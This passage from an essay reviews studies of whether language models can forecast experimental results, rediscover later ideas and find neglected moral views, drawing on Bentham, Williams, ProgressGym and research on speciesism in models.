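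To guard against leakage, Vivalt gave the models no web access, excluded experiments whose findings had appeared earlier, and asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers in her sample, though they recognised some of those she had excluded. A few papers accounted for much of the forecasting error. Their results may have been surprising, but they could also have had unusually large effects or noisy estimates. Vivalt also asks what economists gain from research that "only modestly overturns priors". If most trials find roughly what people expected, accurate forecasts are weak evidence of how a model would do when people are wrong.

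Results in the natural sciences are less encouraging. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. The 15 models tested answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answered about 20%.

The experts, however, could tell which of their answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was easy to predict. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome. Someone choosing among rare ideas needs the ability to tell which answers to trust more than a high average score. Models sometimes have this ability, since in Vivalt's study they gave wider ranges for the effects that proved harder to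 predict.

A model may also be good at judging how something could work but bad at judging whether it will. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,760 advances announced between January 2024 and March 2026. For advances announced after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the approach that succeeded from four options 79.2% of the time. When asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49.1% of the time, compared with 57.0% for always answering no.

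To check for leakage, they compared advances from before and after each model's cutoff and found only modest differences. In *InquiTree* (2026), by contrast, every model except DeepSeek-R1 did noticeably worse on papers published after its cutoff, so memory may have raised the scores on the earlier papers.

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026), by Tu, Liu and colleagues, has the strictest safeguards against agents recalling or looking up the answers. Its 116 tasks ask an agent to rank experiments by outcome. In one example, the agent ranks 13 chemical reactions that differ only in one additive by how much product they yield. The agent has up to eight hours, a computer and monitored web access. A separate program holds the measurements, and the agent must stop if it comes across the source study. Sixteen tasks use laboratory results that nobody had published, so neither training nor a web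 search could have supplied the answers.

The best of the 13 systems scored 0.478 on the 100 public tasks, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. Twelve of the 13 did better than chance on the unpublished experiments. Giving Astra nearly five times as long to work on the public tasks did not improve its score.

The systems' rankings agreed much more with one another than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33). This looks like a coherent error, which Tu and colleagues trace partly to a shared assumption that outcomes rise or fall steadily as conditions change. But their choice of tasks probably exaggerates the error. They avoided experiments in which the outcome rises or falls strictly with one variable, where that assumption would have been correct. They also judged difficulty mainly by how Astra did in a pilot, so the selection favoured public tasks on which at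 least one leading model did poorly.

### Rediscovering later ideas

Forecasting the result of a given experiment is easier than thinking of the idea behind it. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and Gao, 2026) gave models the earlier papers that a later paper built on and asked them to predict the later paper's main insight. It used 17,000 examples, and a language model scored how close each prediction came. As in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models did not have to find the relevant papers themselves, which is a large part of the work.

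*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) removes some of this hindsight. Its models proposed general laws using knowledge available up to June 2025, and the researchers compared 2,983 of these laws with 4,554 papers from the following six months. Laws generated for accuracy made broadly successful predictions, whether or not the model had consulted the literature. But a law that restates what everyone expects would also pass this test.

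Vague ideas may have a similar advantage. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares ranked forecasts of research ideas with later papers. One model, Qwen2.5, matched more of those papers, but its forecasts were also broader. The study can't separate the effect of breadth from real anticipation, and it doesn't settle whether models can anticipate an idea that is both precise and novel.

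*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, tried to separate foresight from memory. It set a cutoff of 2020 and compared several ways of generating questions for future research. In one, GPT-4.1 read earlier abstracts and proposed questions. In another, a program without a language model searched for pairs of abstracts that contradicted each other about the same object, for example about whether a particular substance was present. These contradictions helped predict later research questions, which the program couldn't have memorized. The language model that judged whether questions matched later research might have seen that research in training, so the study also used a 2024 cutoff, after which papers were too recent to be in the model's training data. Searching for contradictions could be useful for finding neglected ideas, because it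 detects conflicts in the published evidence regardless of how many people hold each view.

### Cases in which the consensus was wrong

None of these backtests isolates cases in which the consensus was wrong. Wu and colleagues give one example that resembles such a case. They asked GPT-5.4 which approach would make opioid painkillers safer, and it picked partial activation of the receptor as the most plausible strategy given the existing evidence. The successful approach used compounds that favour a different step in the receptor's chemistry. One example can't show how often this happens, and the model correctly answered most of the other questions of this kind.

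A proper test would record what a group of experts expected before the results came out, then score models separately on the questions most of the experts got wrong. It would also have to count how often the models disagreed with experts who were right, because otherwise a model that always dissented would score well. There would be few useful cases. If one in ten of the 36 papers in Vivalt's full sample had contradicted expectations, only three or four would count.

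Another problem is that these backtests cover only a few months or years after a model's cutoff, while geologists took about half a century to accept that continents move. A consensus that collapses within a year of new evidence was probably weaker to begin with, or faced unusually clear evidence.

Yanjie He's study of policy findings comes closer in one respect, because it separates out those that contradict what an informed layperson would expect. The policy findings date from 1990 to 2020 and were prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data, so the study isn't a backtest. In one version of the questions, the prompt falsely claimed that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. Accuracy on the counter-intuitive questions about the direction of an effect fell from 70% to 41.6%, when guessing would give 33%. Across all the questions about direction, it fell from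 72% to 34.2%. The false claim of expert agreement often caused the models to answer incorrectly when they could otherwise answer correctly.

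## Moral questions, where no proof or experiment decides

Yanjie He could grade the models' answers about daycare fines because researchers had measured the fines' effects. An eighteenth-century reader could not have learned from such a measurement that slavery was wrong. People can neglect moral ideas just as they neglect scientific ones, but no proof checker or laboratory test can verify a moral idea, and it is hard even to say which neglected ones turned out to be right.

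### Reasons to expect moral blind spots

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that modern Western society is probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. He calls a wrong catastrophic if it is serious, large in scale and implicates many members of society. His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, or tortured prisoners, and he suspects that many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they still kept slaves and crucified people. It would be surprising if ours were the first generation not to commit such wrongs unknowingly.

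One could object that Williams condemns earlier societies by today's values, when their members might equally have condemned us. Anyone who distrusts today's values for this reason already accepts that we may be badly mistaken.

His second argument is that many small risks add up. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as our treatment of prisoners or of the world's poor, is not catastrophically wrong. If the risks are independent, our confidence that none of them is should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% risk that at least one is. Williams considers this estimate of the risk conservative, partly because some possible mistakes exclude one another, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. Fifteen mutually exclusive risks of 5% would add up to 75%. A shared cause would instead lower the total risk. If we were either right about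 all 15 or wrong about all of them, it would stay at 5%.

If Williams is right, some neglected moral ideas are correct now, but his argument doesn't show which ones. He assumes moral truths exist and stresses that a society can go wrong in opposite directions. It may be wrong to discount the interests of pigs or fetuses. If neither matters morally, it may be wrong to raise women to believe they should continue unplanned pregnancies. A model that rejected common opinion would still have to choose among these alternatives.

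### Bentham's unpublished defence

Around 1785, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote the first known argument for reforming England's law on homosexuality, which punished sodomy by hanging. The essay, *Offences Against One's Self* (Bentham, 1978), applies the principle of utility, which judges an act by the pleasure and pain it produces. Bentham finds that sex between willing partners causes neither of them pain and gives no one else a reason to fear.

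Bentham then goes through the usual reasons for punishing sex between men. Montesquieu had suggested that it weakened men. Bentham replies that it was common among the ancient Greeks and Romans, who had a reputation for strength and courage. Voltaire had written that it would destroy humankind if it became general. Bentham answers that it could hardly displace desire for women to that extent. He adds that if concern for population justified burning men for sodomy, then "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire", since celibacy would be worse by the same test.

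Bentham wrote this in his opponents' vocabulary, calling the acts "abominations" and the taste for them "perverted". A model could learn to predict those words well without learning the argument's conclusion.

Bentham was anxious about expressing such views and never published the essay, so a training set of every book printed in his lifetime would not include it. A model trained on those books might still have derived his conclusion, because the principle of utility and the ancient histories he relied on were in print. When people are afraid to publish a view, it can be far rarer in texts than in the population. *Chronologic* warns more generally that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of old texts may not be a model of their writers' minds.

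### Later accepted and correct

England and Wales legalised private sex between men over 21 in 1967, and most people there now agree with Bentham, though dozens of other countries still punish it. Geologists also took decades to accept that continents move, but they accepted it because of measurements that anyone could repeat, and no such measurement shows that Bentham was right. Good arguments may have changed people's minds, but so may campaigning, the decline of the churches or getting to know gay people.

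Eugenics shows how much a backtest of moral views can depend on the date chosen for comparison. In 1880 few people wanted the state to sterilise those it considered unfit to have children. By 1930 many scientists and politicians did, a number of American states had passed laws allowing it, and the Supreme Court had upheld one of them. A model trained on text up to 1880 that anticipated support for eugenics would score better for it in a backtest against the opinions of 1930, but worse in one against today's.

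Some philosophers take long-term convergence as evidence of truth. Michael Huemer argues that societies with very different traditions have moved towards liberal values over the centuries, for example by turning against slavery and torture. He thinks the best explanation is that these values are correct and that people have gradually overcome the biases that kept them from seeing this. J. L. Mackie denied that there are objective moral truths and thought that moral codes reflect ways of life. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. Societies would then converge on similar values simply because they had come to live in similar ways.

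The fact that societies converged on a moral view is some evidence for it, but how much depends on why people accepted it. The evidence is weaker if societies copied or conquered one another, and stronger if they reached the view separately and against the interests of powerful people. The spread of abolition is mixed evidence, because it overcame the opposition of rich slave-owners, but European empires also imposed it on places they ruled.

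### Values from successive centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to capture changes in values with language models. They trained Llama 3 further on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing two models per century, 18 in all. They asked the models 5,104 questions, such as whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself, and reduced each model's answers to 19 numbers.

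In one of their tests, an AI system learns the preferences of each century's model in turn and earns up to 45 points for coming close to the values of later centuries. The best system, which simply adopted the current century's preferences, scored 31.7. With the same training method, systems that projected recent changes forward scored at most 31.3. With a different method, the best score was 29.5 with projection and 23.3 without it. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

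They also don't assume which direction counts as progress, so the score measures how well a system anticipates later opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. If later centuries had restored slavery, a system would have gained points for predicting it.

The historical models are also more modern than their dates suggest. They all started from Llama 3, and De Bernardis's experiment with Qwen suggests that light training on old texts leaves much modern knowledge in place. Another modern model had cleaned up the old texts and translated them into modern English. When Qiu and colleagues asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the King, it answered that in many monarchies "the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds like a modern encyclopedia. In their first set of models, answers about basic moral principles hardly differed between centuries. Qiu and colleagues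 suggest that these principles have been stable, but leftover modern training would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that the models' ability to reflect historical trends in values is limited.

A system also can't find new moral concepts by extending a trend, and Qiu and colleagues think such concepts have driven much of moral progress. Bentham's conclusion would have been hard to reach this way too, since England hanged men for sodomy until 1835.

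### Whose opinions models give

Models trained from scratch on old text avoid the problem of a modern starting point. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained only on text from before 1918. The researchers prompted two of them with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time, and the larger one invented population statistics that contradicted each other. But when the researchers gave the larger model a neutral opening for a news report from Warsaw, it wrote a birth notice. These few samples show that the models learned such prejudice, but not how often it appears unprompted.

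Santurkar and colleagues compared modern language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' views differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Base models came closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closest to liberals and people with more education and money. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, people who talked to GPT-5.5 about moral questions mostly found its answers close to their own values, though some thought it had a liberal bias.

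An assistant's default moral opinions may therefore differ from those of the majority and from those most common in its pretraining text. Post-training can replace one group's consensus with another's. This may bring a model closer to the truth on some questions and further from it on others, but we can't tell which from the polls.

### Interests that most text discounts

Most people eat meat, so those who think farming animals for food is seriously wrong are in the minority. Whether they are right is disputed. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested how models treat speciesism (discrimination based on species). With help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they wrote 1,003 statements, including one in which the speaker loves their soft new pigskin jacket. They asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong.

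On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. They judged 49% of the statements about fur wrong but only 28% of those about meat, in line with Western custom. More capable models were not consistently more critical. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet judged 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements wrong.

The gap between 86% and 34% suggests that the models had learned the critics' concept without adopting their verdict by default. The models weren't necessarily mistaken, because someone can accept that eating meat treats species differently and still think it permissible. The researchers also had no human answers to these statements for comparison.

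The comparisons that included human answers gave mixed results. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesist attitudes, Americans averaged about 3.6 and seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when asked which of two sinking boats to save, the models nearly always chose one person over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. Adults did so less often, and children aged five to nine much less often.

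A third test described a dying human and a dying chimpanzee, with medicine for only one. When both had the same mental capacities, people still favoured the human, while all seven models showed no preference. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacities, five models favoured the chimpanzee. So models can depart from majority opinion by default. But the questionnaires were probably in the models' training data, and the wording drew attention to mental capacity, which may have led the models to rely on it.

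Jotautaitė and colleagues also had four models continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, the models objected 95% of the time. When it was a pig, cow or chicken, 59.4% of the continuations raised no objection. The researchers suspect that both the training text and post-training aimed at human preferences contribute to this, but tested neither. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) reports that the text used to train language models contains patterns of denying that animals have minds.

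Prompting can partly reverse the default. In *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024), a prompt against speciesism led GPT-4 to reject speciesist practices more often than it accepted them. But whoever writes such a prompt has already decided which view to promote.

### Choosing without a checker

A model can write a competent case for veganism, for banning abortion or for bringing back hanging, but how well a case is written doesn't show whether it is right. If a judge accepts correct and incorrect moral views equally often, the share of correct views will be the same among those it accepts as among those it examines, however many it examines.

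Moral arguments often include factual claims, which people can check. Bentham used history to answer Montesquieu's claim about weakness, and biologists can investigate whether fish feel pain. Williams points out that one person might support a persecution because of a false belief about a conspiracy, and another because of a false belief about what justice requires. Evidence about the conspiracy could change the first person's mind but not the second's.

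For what remains, we can check whether a view is consistent with principles people already accept. Bentham did this when he compared sodomy with celibacy. So did some participants in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, who pointed out that talkie's answers supported equality in general but not in judgements about particular groups. A model could search for such contradictions systematically, as the program in the astronomy backtest did with abstracts, and might find neglected ideas that nobody had specifically asked for.

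A contradiction shows that a person's views need to change, but not how. Someone who objects to killing dogs but not pigs could become consistent by giving up either attitude, or could argue that the animals differ in a relevant way. Bentham's comparison undermined the argument from population, but his opponents could have appealed to scripture instead.

Consistency can also lead to conclusions that most people would reject. The models that were indifferent between a human and an equally capable chimpanzee seemed to be ranking individuals by mental capacity. Nearly all of them also favoured a human with high capacity over one with low capacity, much more strongly than people did. One could accept this preference for the sake of consistency, or take it as a reason to reject ranking by mental capacity.

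A thoroughly bad moral code may contain no contradictions. A code that ranks people by birth and applies that ranking everywhere is the moral counterpart of a coherent error, and Krestnikov's networks showed no general preference for the truth over coherent errors. The philosopher John Rawls proposed adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium. But people who start from different convictions may reach different equilibria. If a language model did the adjusting, the result could depend on whose convictions it had learned in training.
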